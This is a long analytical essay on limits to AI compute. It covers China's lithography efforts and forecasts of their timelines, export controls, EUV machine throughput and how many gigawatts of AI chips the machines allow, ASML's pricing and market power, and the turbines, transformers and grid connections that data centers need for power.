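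Chinese light sources are also far too weak. In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a startup in Shanghai, showed one with an output of just over 15 watts. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* puts ASML's production sources at about 600 watts and reports that a group in Harbin has reached around 100 watts by a different method. According to EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026), Langdao's product page lists a 1,000-watt laser and more than 100 hours of continuous operation, but it is unclear whether the page describes the model on display. If it does, about 1.5 percent of the laser's power becomes EUV light. At the same efficiency, a 600-watt source would need a 40-kilowatt laser and would have to survive far more heat.

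Langdao says that 90 percent of the EUV light source's components are domestic, which would reduce the need for salvage. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) names power and long-term stability as the main remaining problems and puts mass production three to five years away. Even then, the light source is only one part of a lithography machine (Tom's Hardware, *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*).

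*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubt China can develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in South Korea, suspects that China publicizes prototypes partly to persuade other countries that export controls are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University adds that state-funded projects have to show results. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, is similarly skeptical and describes state money going to overlapping projects, some of which keep their political support even though the technology isn't viable.

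### How long it might take

In June 2026, AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used ASML's history to estimate when China might reach large-scale commercial production. One of its methods starts with the 23 years between the founding of the American EUV research consortium in 1997 and TSMC's first 5-nanometer production with EUV in 2020. China's effort began in 2015 or 2021, depending on what counts as a serious start, so the same interval would put production between 2038 and 2044.

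The other method matches China's best machine to an old ASML machine. AI Futures Project judges the Shenzhen prototype to be roughly level with the demonstration machines ASML shipped from 2006 to 2008. ASML's technology took another 12 to 14 years to reach 5-nanometer production.

| Milestone in large-scale use | Counting from the start of the effort | Counting from the best machine in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
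| Chinese immersion DUV machines making 7 nm chips | 2032–2038 | 2033–2036 |
| Chinese EUV machines making 5 nm chips | 2038–2044 | 2037–2039 |

The second method may overestimate China's progress. Research centers used ASML's demonstration machines to print wafers, and there is no report of the Shenzhen machine doing so. If the Shenzhen machine is closer to ASML's first working prototype, which Reuters dates to 2001, the same calculation gives 2044. But China can skip some of ASML's detours, such as trying to make the light from xenon before switching to tin. AI Futures Project treats its dates as starting points to be adjusted for differences like these.

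The bank UBS also thinks Chinese EUV is unlikely within ten years but expects high-volume immersion DUV in two to five years, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is more optimistic and expects China to have its own advanced lithography tools by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang thinks China will develop its own advanced lithography chipmaking tools*. Some of the disagreement is about what counts as success. ASML shipped its first EUV machine 13 years before chips made with EUV appeared in a phone, so China could have a machine that prints chips in 2030 and still be years from selling many of those chips.

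### Five DUV machines, and chips without EUV

In July 2026 news came out that China had begun producing its own immersion DUV machines, which put water between the lens and the wafer. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), a Reuters report, names the manufacturer as the state-owned Shanghai Aishengna. The company has absorbed teams from SMEE, China's oldest lithography firm, and Yuliangsheng, a startup with links to Huawei. The company reportedly planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027.

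ASML expects to ship 130 immersion machines in 2026 and to raise its capacity by 30 percent in 2027, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). That increase of 39 machines is nearly twice what China plans to make in the whole year. Delays at Japanese suppliers held back Chinese output, which shows that the Chinese machines are not fully domestic.

The machines' quality is harder to judge because nobody has published their speed or overlay. Reuters' source says they need more testing and are far from matching ASML's. The Financial Times compared an earlier Yuliangsheng prototype with a machine ASML introduced in 2008. JP Morgan analysts warned that making a few machines is very different from making ones that run reliably for thousands of wafers.

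AI Futures Project's forecast of the mid-2030s was for large-scale production of 7-nanometer chips, and it already took account of Yuliangsheng's prototype and its plans for 2027. ChinaTechNews.com nonetheless presents the news as an embarrassment for the forecast, then barely a month old. Chinese chipmakers using 20 of the machines to make chips for sale would be a much better reason to bring the date forward. A working machine doesn't guarantee customers, either. Nikon also sells immersion machines, and in 2024 it had 1.3 percent of the market to ASML's 98.7 percent.

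SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has got further without EUV than many people thought possible. It makes 7-nanometer chips with repeated DUV exposures, which lowers yields and causes more alignment errors. It makes Huawei's Kirin 9030 chip with its latest process, N+3. Huawei lost access to TSMC in 2020, so it has reason to accept chips that cost more to make. SMIC has also been trying to reach 5 nanometers but apparently hasn't achieved a viable yield.

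TSMC was already making 7-nanometer chips in 2018. SMIC has managed without EUV machines, but it still depends on ASML, whose DUV machines print every advanced chip China makes.

### Why etching tools were easier to copy

China has done much better with other chipmaking equipment than with lithography. Tom's Hardware reports that in 2025 domestic firms supplied more than 40 percent of the etching and deposition tools that Chinese fabs bought, but only 18 percent of the lithography tools, mostly for older chips and packaging. Across all equipment the domestic share was 35 percent, up from about 10 percent three years earlier. Naura, a Chinese maker of etching and deposition tools, became the fifth-largest chip equipment maker in the world.

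These are shares of purchases, so they don't show that Chinese etchers match Lam Research's best. In March 2026 a co-founder of SMIC and the heads of several large chip companies, including Naura, jointly called China's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak." Still, chipmakers are using the tools in production. YMTC, a memory maker that used to get about half its equipment from American suppliers, is moving toward fabs that use mostly Chinese tools.

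One reason for the difference is that etching and deposition firms found customers. Chipmakers had to buy domestic tools when American controls cut them off from foreign ones, and the toolmakers could learn from real production. But ASML kept selling DUV machines to China, about 180 between 2021 and 2024, so a fab that could buy one had little reason to risk its wafers on SMEE's. A Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that no chipmaker had dared to use a domestic lithography machine in its fab.

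Etching and deposition tools are also easier for a newcomer to start making than EUV lithography machines. A fab has many etching and deposition steps, some much less demanding than others, and several foreign companies knew how to make the equipment. An EUV rival also has to copy the components made by ASML's core suppliers, because their contracts bar them from selling EUV components to anyone else. Chinese firms have barely begun research on EUV photoresists, and they supply less than 1 percent of the market even for DUV photoresists.

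It is hard to say how much each of these reasons matters. Since the end of 2025, Chinese fabs adding capacity have had to get at least half the equipment for it from domestic suppliers. If the lack of customers was the main obstacle, this rule should speed up Chinese lithography. If the main obstacle was optics and precision, the rule will mostly give Chinese fabs worse machines.

No Chinese company had come close to matching ASML's technology, but ASML could still lose money. China's share of its system sales fell from 41 percent in 2024 to 14 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Export controls and the push to buy Chinese equipment both contributed to the drop.

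### What export controls add to the lag

China's lag reflects export controls as well as technical difficulty. The United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to block EUV sales to China, and ASML says it has never sold an EUV machine to a customer there. Chinese engineers therefore can't learn by running one, and they have to obtain many of its parts through intermediaries. Controls on advanced etching, deposition and measuring tools also make it harder to test a lithography machine on the finest chips. Reuters' sources say restrictions have slowed China for years.

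But China was far behind before these controls. The government set up SMEE in 2002 to develop DUV machines. SMEE built a prototype for 90-nanometer chips in 2011 and has sold almost none. During most of that time Chinese chipmakers could buy better machines from ASML, so SMEE had to overcome the technical difficulty and a much stronger competitor. The controls removed some of that competition but made parts harder to get. Lifting them would give Chinese toolmakers better parts but fewer customers, so it might not help them catch up.

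Export controls could soon cover machines that China already has. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), by a pseudonymous writer on chipmaking, estimates that 350 advanced lithography machines running in China depend on ASML for parts and service. The MATCH Act, which by November 2026 was part of the Senate's defense bill, would ban sales of immersion machines to China, and the Senate version would also stop ASML from servicing those already installed. Chinese fabs have prepared by hiring outside engineers and buying gray-market parts.

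Part of the scarcity for Chinese buyers is legal. AI could help them keep old machines running or develop replacements. But even if ASML made twice as many EUV machines, China still wouldn't be allowed to buy one. Governments could end the legal scarcity at any time, without any technical progress.

### Other ways around

Some companies want to replace ASML's technology instead of copying it. Substrate, a startup in San Francisco, is developing lithography with X-rays, which have even shorter wavelengths than EUV, an idea researchers explored in the 1990s. According to AIChief, which reposted a TechCrunch interview with ASML's chief executive, Substrate has raised more than $100 million and reached a valuation of over $1 billion. In 2025 it published images of fine test patterns, but these give little evidence of how many wafers a machine could print an hour or how well it could align 100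 layers.

xLight, another American startup, wants to replace only the light source. A particle accelerator would power free-electron lasers, which make light by sending fast electrons through magnets, and pipes would carry the light to ASML's machines around the fab. Liang (2026), in *xLight bets on EUV light source, eyes ASML deal*, describes a plan to supply light as a utility. xLight would need ASML's cooperation, which may be hard to get. In September 2026, according to Shilov (2026), in *ASML snubs Elon Musk-backed particle accelerator chipmaking tech*, ASML turned down an accelerator-based approach and stayed with its own plasma sources. Even if xLight succeeded, chipmakers would still need ASML's machines, although xLight might take a share of the profit.

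Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing are working on a different accelerator source, which would need a ring 100 to 150 meters around. They have reportedly received money for a test site, but the project is still academic. Another Chinese project, Xizhi, uses a beam of electrons to draw the pattern directly on the wafer. This requires no mask, but drawing a pattern bit by bit is much slower than projecting it all at once. CSIS calls the project heavily advertised and expects little commercial payoff.

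Other newcomers want to compete with TSMC and would be ASML's customers. Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022 with heavy government support, licensed 2-nanometer technology from IBM. It can buy EUV machines freely, so it is a better test than SMIC of what money can buy without export controls. In July 2025, Rapidus announced that it had made working test transistors, and it was aiming for volume production in 2027. Test transistors show that the process can work, but not what its yield will be.

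Elon Musk's Terafab, which he announced in 2026 partly to get chips for Tesla, is at an earlier stage. Zafar (2026) reports in *ASML CEO Warns Europe is 'Quite Behind' in AI Race* that ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, expects Terafab to need as much equipment as fabs that make millions of wafers a month. In Bloomberg Television's *ASML CEO on AI Demand, Data Centers in Space and Musk's Terafab* (2026), Fouquet says ASML has to make sure it can supply such projects. Terafab could weaken TSMC's position while making ASML's machines even scarcer.

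ASML's chief executive, Fouquet, told TechCrunch in 2026 that no one was coming for the company. He has an interest in saying so, but the evidence supports him for the next few years, because none of these companies has shown a machine that could replace one of ASML's in volume production. Whether he is right over ten years or more depends on how much AI helps them.

### Would AI help followers more than leaders?

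Generally capable AI would give followers expertise they now have to hire or steal. SMIC's engineers have less experience at the frontier than those at TSMC, Samsung and Intel, and AI Futures Project suggests they may find it harder to tell whether the lithography machine or some other step has spoiled a wafer. AI could do much of that diagnosis and also write software for the machines, which run on millions of lines of code. But if SMIC's yields are low, it has fewer good wafers to test a new machine on, and AI can't supply those directly.

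A rough calculation suggests that AI could bring Chinese EUV production forward by several years. AI Futures Project's method, counted from the Shenzhen prototype, puts production in 2037 to 2039. If AI reaches general capability at the start of 2030, seven to nine years of work would remain. If thinking takes up 60 percent of that time, the same guess as for ASML's own program, making it instant would bring production forward to about 2033. Halving the physical trials as well would bring it to 2031. This assumes that China can get the parts and that its AI is as good and as plentiful as anyone else's. The second assumption is doubtful because AI runs on chips that China is short of.

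Even in the fastest case, China would be doing in 2031 what TSMC did in 2020. By then ASML and TSMC would have the same AI and far more machines to run experiments on. AI would therefore probably help followers more than leaders in reaching a fixed target, such as 5-nanometer chips, and help leaders more in developing the next generation of technology.

China may only need to reach a fixed level of chip technology. If it can make plenty of 5-nanometer chips on its own machines, those chips will no longer be scarce there, and ASML will have lost a large market even if it still makes the world's best machines.

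ASML expects AI's effect on chipmaking to unfold over 10 to 15 years, according to TechSpot's *ASML says AI's effect on chipmaking will unfold* (2026). If so, much of the benefit would come too late to bring China's dates forward by more than a few years. But Fouquet admitted to TechCrunch that ASML had not foreseen the AI boom at all, so its timetable for AI deserves some caution.

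## How many AI chips the machines allow, and who profits

Until someone else builds a working EUV machine, ASML's machines limit how many advanced AI chips the world can make. Dylan Patel, whose firm SemiAnalysis sells research on the chip industry, estimated that limit in a March 2026 podcast interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. He expects lithography to become the tightest bottleneck for AI computing by 2028 or 2029.

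### From machines to gigawatts

The AI industry measures computing capacity by the electricity the chips draw. A gigawatt is roughly what a large nuclear reactor produces. To fill a one-gigawatt data center with Nvidia's Rubin chips, chipmakers need about 55,000 wafers from a 3-nanometer process, 6,000 from a 5-nanometer process and 170,000 wafers of DRAM memory. Each 3-nanometer wafer passes through an EUV machine about 20 times, for a total of 1.1 million exposures. Patel estimates about 2 million exposures for all the wafers, so the 5-nanometer and DRAM wafers must average about five each.

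Patel assumes that an EUV machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time. In a year it then makes

75 × 8,760 × 0.9 ≈ 590,000 exposures

Making a gigawatt of AI chips a year therefore takes about 3.4 machines, which Patel rounds up to 3.5. Chipmakers had 250 to 300 EUV machines at the time, and Patel expected ASML to add 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and slightly more than 100 a year by 2030. That would bring the total to about 700 machines, enough to make 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they made nothing else.

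The industry was adding only 20 to 30 gigawatts a year at the time of the interview. But Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wants his company to add a gigawatt a week by 2030, which is a quarter of Patel's total. Elon Musk has talked of putting 100 gigawatts a year into space. Together, the two plans would use three quarters of the machines, leaving a quarter for all other chips, including those for phones.

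At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, 20 to 30 gigawatts should need only 70 to 105 machines. But Patel argues that AI can't take much more capacity from phones and PCs, because Nvidia is already the largest customer of both TSMC and the memory maker SK Hynix. These claims are hard to reconcile. Either other products still use most of the EUV capacity, or the machines expose fewer wafers than Patel assumes.

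### How fast the machines run

The rate of 75 wafers an hour is the least certain number in the estimate. According to ASML's *Q1 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), the company has raised the NXE:3800E's throughput from 220 to 230 wafers an hour, three times Patel's figure. But van Gerven notes that the original rating assumed a dose of 30 millijoules of light per square centimeter. Chipmakers tend to need higher doses for smaller features, to limit random defects. The trade site SemiWiki calculates that doses above 100 millijoules would slow even a machine with a 500-watt source to under 100 wafers an hour.

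Records from working fabs suggest still lower rates. In *Assessing EUV Wafer Output*, Fred Chen (2023) calculated from ASML's data that the average machine exposed 904 wafers a day in late 2022, or fewer than 40 an hour. The machines were available about 90 percent of the time, as Patel also assumes, so breakdowns can't explain the low rate. Chen concludes that the machines either stood idle more than 60 percent of the time or ran much more slowly than their ratings. Idle machines are plausible because memory makers were about to lose money in the slump of 2023, and the average may be higher now.

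The table shows how much the rate matters.

| Rate | Exposures per machine per year | Machines per gigawatt | Gigawatts a year from 700 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 904 a day (average in late 2022) | 330,000 | 6.1 | 115 |
| 75 an hour (Patel) | 590,000 | 3.4 | 207 |
| 150 an hour | 1.18 million | 1.7 | 414 |
| 230 an hour (NXE:3800E rating) | 1.81 million | 1.1 | 635 |

If the machines ran twice as fast as Patel assumes, the ceiling would double to about 400 gigawatts. The bottom row is unrealistic for 2030, since many of the 700 machines will be older, slower models and chipmakers often need higher doses. But Patel left out future improvements to keep the calculation simple. ASML plans to introduce a machine in 2027 rated at 260 wafers an hour, and it also sells upgrades for machines already in fabs. A range of 100 to 400 gigawatts therefore fits the evidence better than a single figure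 of 200.

### ASML's plans have already changed

Patel expected ASML to make little more than 100 machines in 2030, even if its suppliers expanded very aggressively. ASML may reach that number in 2028. In April 2026, it planned to make at least 60 standard EUV machines that year and at least 80 in 2027. In July, ASML (2026) raised the 2026 figure to about 65, announced 30 percent more capacity for 2027 and said it was investigating another 30 percent for 2028. These increases would allow about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028.

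By October even this was too little. In ASML's *Q3 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Fouquet says the company has to do more, especially from 2028 on. Customers were ordering machines for 2028 and showing interest in orders for 2029 and sometimes 2030. Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) quotes him as saying that planned supply will not fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028.

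The new plans raise Patel's ceiling by a smaller percentage than they raise annual output. If ASML reaches 110 machines in 2028 and stays there, chipmakers will have about 755 by the end of 2030, enough for 216 gigawatts a year at Patel's rate. If ASML instead keeps expanding by 30 percent a year, it will make about 186 machines in 2030, and chipmakers will have about 865, enough for 247 gigawatts. Nearly doubling Patel's forecast of annual output would raise the ceiling by only about a quarter, because most of the machines in use in 2030 will have come from earlier years. The last machines shipped in 2030 would also contribute little that year, since they take months to install.

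Wafer capacity can grow faster than the number of machines because newer machines are faster. On its July earnings call, ASML (2026) said that the machines it ships in 2027 will add about 45 percent more wafer capacity than those it ships in 2026, although it will ship only 30 percent more of them.

Under these plans, the number of EUV machines in use would grow by about 25 percent a year through 2028. The Samsung engineer forecast growth of at most 18.2 percent in leading-edge chip capacity, even with AI and robots. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because newer nodes tend to need more EUV exposures per wafer. Still, even without generally capable AI, high demand is already speeding up the supply of machines.

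### Difficulty or caution?

Some of the delay is physical. A fab takes two to three years to build, while a data center takes less than a year, and Amazon has built some in eight months. ASML assembles and tests each EUV machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies the pieces to the customer, then reassembles and retests it. Patel estimates that ZEISS makes only about a thousand optical elements for EUV a year and probably has fewer than a thousand people working on them, and it can't quickly train more.

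Much of the rest of the delay comes from doubts about demand. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building fabs. Patel says that by 2024 it was clear that AI models that reason at length would need far more memory, but it took a year for prices to reflect this and another three to six months for the companies to start building. Fabs take two years to build, so large amounts of new space won't be ready until late 2027 or 2028. More than a third of the roughly three and a half years between the first signs of the shortage and the new fabs passed before construction began. Meanwhile, memory makers are so short of clean rooms to put machines in that Micron, an American memory maker, bought a fab from a Taiwanese company that made older chips.

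Modest caution at each company can also add up along a supply chain. Patel describes AI companies asking for a certain number of chips, Nvidia planning for slightly fewer, and some suppliers further back planning for only half. If each of four companies in a row prepares to meet 80 percent of what its customer asks for, the last will prepare for only 41 percent of the original demand.

ASML made this kind of mistake itself. In 2025 it expected weak demand for immersion DUV machines and had ZEISS prepare for far fewer than customers ended up wanting. ASML then started 2026 with too few of these machines and had to speed up production to match the previous year's 130. Its long-term forecasts were also too low. Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q3 2025 Investor Call earnings summary* gives a projection of €44 to €60 billion in sales for 2030. A year later, ASML expected to sell €44 to €45 billion in 2026.

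EUV output has also responded to demand faster than technical difficulty alone would allow. ASML expects to ship over 50 percent more EUV machines in 2026 than in 2025, and it says it can achieve both 30 percent increases by making better use of its existing clean rooms. So caution caused part of the earlier shortage. Going well beyond 110 machines a year will be harder, because ASML may run out of space and its suppliers may need new equipment.

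Buyers can overcome suppliers' caution with money. Many already do this by signing long-term agreements with chipmakers, which then feel safer ordering machines from ASML. Patel suggests that an investor could go further and pay ASML a billion dollars for the right to buy ten EUV machines in two years, then sell that right to a chipmaker. This would give ASML an early sign of demand, but Patel doubts that it would agree. Suppliers have good reasons to be careful. If AI spending fell, the AI companies that had urged them to expand could stop ordering and leave them with empty factories.

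### Getting more from fewer exposures

Chipmakers could avoid the EUV bottleneck by using older fabs, which can produce 7-nanometer chips with DUV machines. Dwarkesh Patel asked in the interview why this wouldn't work. In one common number format, Nvidia's newer B100 is only about three times as fast as its 7-nanometer A100, and some of that gain comes from better design. If the industry had as much 7-nanometer capacity as 3-nanometer capacity, and each older wafer provided half as much computing power, the older fabs would add 50 percent to the supply of computing power.

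Dylan Patel replied that the comparison makes old chips look too good. Newer chips gain most in the shorter number formats that AI now uses. Large models also run on many chips at once, and these chips spend time waiting for data from one another. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, spread one model across 160 chips. Data moves at tens of terabytes a second within a chip, about one terabyte a second between chips in the same rack, and about a tenth of that between racks. Smaller transistors let each chip do more of the work, so less data has to move between chips.

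Patel says, for example, that Nvidia's Blackwell chips can run some models about 20 times as fast as the previous generation, Hopper, although their raw computing speed is only two to three times as high. This shows how much communication matters, but it is weak evidence against older fabs, because Hopper and Blackwell use the same manufacturing node and the gain came from better design and networking. Patel accepts that some of those improvements would also work at 7 nanometers. AI could help design chips that use them.

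Even if a 7-nanometer wafer provided only a tenth as much computing as a 3-nanometer one, making equal numbers of both would provide 10 percent more computing than the 3-nanometer wafers alone. Patel thinks companies might use the older fabs if they become desperate enough to accept the higher cost and power use. ASML says chipmakers are already adding capacity for AI products at the older 5- and 4-nanometer nodes, though these also use EUV.

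Putting more chips in one package also reduces the waiting. Blackwell joins two large chips, and Nvidia plans to join four in Rubin Ultra. Huawei has also moved from one to two in its Ascend AI chips, partly because it can improve packaging faster than it can shrink transistors. But a package with four chips still takes four times the wafer area of one chip. Patel points out that most packaging methods that help 7-nanometer chips also help 3-nanometer ones, so the older chips wouldn't catch up.

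Using a different type of memory could save more exposures. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which takes three to four times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM. Switching to ordinary DRAM would produce more memory from the same number of wafers, but it would deliver data 20 to 40 times more slowly through the same length of a chip's edge. The slower memory might suit long jobs that nobody is waiting for. Patel is skeptical that customers want slower AI, even at a much lower price, and says Anthropic could already offer it but doesn't.

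Memory makers also hope to stack DRAM cells vertically by the end of the decade or soon after, which would produce many more bits per EUV exposure. But Patel estimates that more than half of the exposures are for the 3-nanometer wafers, so even if memory needed no EUV, the ceiling would rise by at most about 80 percent. High-NA machines could reduce the exposures for processors too, because customers report that one High-NA exposure can replace three standard ones on some layers. Samsung plans to use them in volume production from 2028 and TSMC from around 2030, so most of the benefit will come after the period Patel looked at.

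Better algorithms get more useful work out of the same number of gigawatts. Patel says GPT-5.4 is much better than GPT-4 and cheaper to run, so an H100 can produce more and better text with it. This would make chips less scarce if demand were fixed, but so far better models have attracted so many new users and uses that the rental price of an H100 has risen.

### Who gets the money

Patel estimates that a one-gigawatt data center costs about $50 billion. The 3.5 EUV machines needed to make its chips in one year cost about $1.2 billion, or 2.4 percent of that. But the machines last many years, and over ten years they could make chips for ten such data centers. Those data centers would cost $500 billion, so the machines' price would be about a quarter of a percent of the total.

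TSMC's share also looks small. The 55,000 3-nanometer wafers for a gigawatt would cost $1.65 billion, about 3 percent of the data center's cost, if TSMC charged the $30,000 it charges for each of its newer 2-nanometer wafers. This leaves out packaging and the smaller number of 5-nanometer wafers, but TSMC presumably charges less for 3-nanometer wafers.

Nvidia and the memory makers earn much more than ASML. Dwarkesh Patel put Nvidia's earnings at about $40 billion in one quarter, compared with the roughly $100 billion that TSMC had invested over three years, only part of it for Nvidia's chips. Dylan Patel estimates that memory accounts for about 30 percent of what the largest technology companies will invest in 2026, although some of that is Nvidia's markup on the memory it resells. Phone memory has risen from $3 or $4 a gigabyte to about $12, and Dylan Patel expects memory prices to double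 or triple again. Chen's *Estimating EUV Production Wafer Throughput in 2026* puts SK Hynix's 2025 profit at $32 billion. ASML made about €10.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026, a much better period for it than the year before.

Memory makers show how a shortage can be profitable without a strong moat. Several companies make DRAM, and they were losing money on it as recently as 2023. Their profits are high now because they all stopped building fabs before demand jumped. New fabs could end the shortage. ASML's monopoly is much more secure, but its gross margin, the share of sales left after the direct costs of production, rose only from 53 percent in the first quarter of 2026 to 57.5 percent in the third. Much of that increase came from upgrade sales and higher volumes, not higher prices.

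Nvidia's profits come partly from good chips and partly from ordering early. It made firm commitments to TSMC before Google and Amazon did, and SemiAnalysis expects it to have more than 70 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometer capacity by 2027. Patel says that when Google asked for more, TSMC could offer perhaps 5 to 10 percent extra for 2026. The scarcity of TSMC's wafers and ASML's machines therefore lets Nvidia charge more than it could for its designs alone. According to Patel, TSMC had not raised its prices by March, even though customers wanted more than it could make.

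### Why ASML doesn't charge more

Patel calls ASML one of the most generous companies in the world, because it has never raised the price of its EUV machines by more than their performance improved. The machines started at about $150 million each, and Patel expects them to reach $400 million by 2028. If ASML doubled its prices, the cost of a data center would barely rise.

TSMC would notice if the cost of EUV doubled, though, because EUV accounts for about 28 percent of the cost of a 3-nanometer wafer, and each wafer could become 28 percent more expensive to produce. TSMC could try to pass the increase on to customers such as Nvidia, but it would have to renegotiate with them. *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that ASML plans to raise prices across its equipment despite resistance from TSMC, its largest customer. ASML sells EUV machines to only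 a handful of chipmakers and needs their help to develop the next ones, so it can't easily replace any of them.

TSMC also has some alternatives. An analyst on ASML's July call recalled that TSMC had described High-NA machines, ASML's newest, as too expensive. The analyst suggested that exposing a layer three times on a standard machine might be competitive. ASML's older machines therefore limit what it can charge for its High-NA machines.

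Long lead times delay the effect of any price increase on sales. In July, ASML's finance chief said the shortage gave the company more freedom to raise prices, but that this wouldn't affect sales immediately. By October, ASML had completed price talks with its main customers, and it expects some of the effect in 2027 and all of it from 2028. Long contracts cause a similar delay at CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. More than 98 percent of its capacity is on contracts of over three years, so it can't raise prices on that capacity when chips become scarcer.

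Governments limit ASML's bargaining power too. Chinese chipmakers might pay more for EUV machines than anyone else, but export controls stop ASML from selling to them. China is also funding new competitors to ASML, and Japan is funding one to TSMC. Very high prices would give other governments a reason to do the same. ASML's restraint on pricing may therefore be partly self-interested, since a lower price gives others less reason to create an alternative, as in Garicano's model, and so may help ASML keep its monopoly for longer.

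Generally capable AI would make this restraint more expensive. Patel says some AI companies have signed two- to three-year contracts for H100s at $2.40 an hour, about $21,000 a year, although the chips cost their owners only $1.40 an hour to buy and run. If AI on one H100 could do $100,000 worth of office work a year, there would be $79,000 left to divide after the rent. AI companies with old contracts would keep much of it at first, unless competition forced them to pass it on to their customers. As those contracts ran out, the chips' owners could charge more, and then so could Nvidia, the memory makers, TSMC and eventually ASML.

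## Why electricity is easier to expand than chipmaking

AI chips also need power, and the turbines, transformers and power lines that supply it take a long time to deliver and install. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, calls power grids the main bottleneck for AI, ahead of chips. If that is right, the makers of power equipment could have a moat as strong as ASML's.

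### How much power data centers need

In its annual outlook, published in November 2026, the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects data centers to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, double the current level (Kitson, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, 2026). The forecast assumes governments' stated policies (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). The IEA names slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment, chip packaging and memory as limits on growth.

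The forecast has barely changed during a year of enormous investment. The IEA's April report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* put demand at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 and 950 in 2030. It said bottlenecks made faster growth before 2030 less likely, but that demand could exceed the forecast afterward.

Using 1,000 terawatt-hours a year means drawing an average of 114 gigawatts. By 2030, chipmakers may have enough EUV machines to make 100 to 400 gigawatts' worth of AI chips a year, if they made nothing else. The IEA's forecast implies that data centers' average demand will grow by only about 12 gigawatts a year. If data centers use half their capacity on average, they would need about 24 gigawatts of new capacity a year, which is roughly what Patel says the industry was already adding in early 2026. So the IEA expects little acceleration, although AI companies are planning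 for a lot. The IEA also accounted for chip shortages, so its forecast isn't evidence that power alone is the limit.

Even in 2030, data centers would use only about 3 percent of the world's electricity. The problem is getting large amounts of it to a few places quickly. Morales counts 93 large AI sites with a combined planned capacity of around 50 gigawatts, about as much as Britain uses at its peak. The Chinese outlet Jiemian News reports that in some of the fastest-growing markets, planned data centers would together need more power than the whole market now uses at its peak.

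### Turbines, transformers and the queue for the grid

The IEA expects natural gas to supply about 60 percent of the electricity for American data centers by 2030. Only GE Vernova, Siemens and Mitsubishi make the large turbines for combined-cycle plants, the most efficient kind of gas plant. According to *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter's summary of the IEA's April report, orders for gas turbines rose 70 percent in 2025, and a new customer now waits about five years. That wait is about twice as long as it takes to build a fab.

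The hardest parts of a gas turbine to make are the blades just behind the burner. The gas that hits them can be hotter than the melting point of their nickel alloy, and their rapid spin puts them under great strain. Ordinary metal consists of many small crystals, and in these conditions it slowly stretches and cracks along the boundaries between them. The most demanding turbines therefore use blades that are each a single crystal.

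To make a single-crystal turbine blade, a foundry pours molten alloy into a ceramic mold and slowly lowers the mold out of a furnace, so that the metal hardens from the bottom up. A narrow spiral passage at the bottom lets only one crystal through, and that crystal grows to fill the mold. Thin ceramic cores inside the mold leave channels for cooling air, and the foundry dissolves them afterward. If the metal cools unevenly, a second crystal can form and ruin the blade.

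This is much like raising a fab's yield. A competitor can buy a blade, cut it open and analyze the alloy, but can't learn from it how fast the foundry lowered the mold or how it kept the temperature even. As in a fab, a foundry would still have to test any settings that AI suggested.

Two American companies, Howmet and Precision Castparts, are the best-known independent suppliers of single-crystal turbine blades. Some engine makers, such as Rolls-Royce, cast their own, and China and Russia can also make them. Foundries often supply both power plants and jet engines, so the two industries compete for the same capacity. Dwarkesh Patel recalled Elon Musk saying in an earlier interview that the wait for the blades of one particular turbine ran beyond 2030.

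A transformer raises the voltage of electricity so that it can travel long distances with little loss, or lowers it again for use. The technology dates from the 1880s and many companies have mastered it, yet buyers wait two to three years for a new transformer. Large transformers are often custom-built and need special steel and a lot of skilled manual work. They are scarce mainly because there are too few factories and trained workers, so high prices should eventually end the shortage.

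The wait for a grid connection has more to do with planning and construction than with any single machine. The grid operator first studies whether its lines and power plants can handle the new load, and then may have to build more. A new transmission line often takes four to eight years in rich countries. According to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*, more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects worldwide are waiting to connect, including power plants and batteries as well as data centers.

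The IEA estimates that up to 1,600 gigawatts of the projects in this queue could connect soon if grid operators used better technology and regulators allowed more flexible connections. One such technology measures how much power a line can safely carry in the present weather, so the operator doesn't have to assume worst-case weather. Developers often apply for more connections than they will use, so the true backlog is probably smaller than 2,500 gigawatts.

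### Ways around the wait

A data center can avoid much of the wait by generating power on site. Large turbines are in short supply, but Patel says data centers can "just be inefficient" and use other equipment. Patel's firm tracks at least 16 companies that make gas-fired generating equipment.

Some of them turn jet engines into small turbines. This only partly avoids the blade shortage, since jet engines need similar blades. Piston engines don't need these blades, and about ten companies make suitable engines. Patel suggests that engine makers such as Cummins could shift capacity to data centers as car production declines. The cloud company Nebius is already using ship engines to power a data center for Microsoft in New Jersey. Patel also thinks Bloom Energy can quickly expand production of its fuel cells, which produce electricity from gas without burning it. Another option is solar panels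 with batteries, which need no gas.

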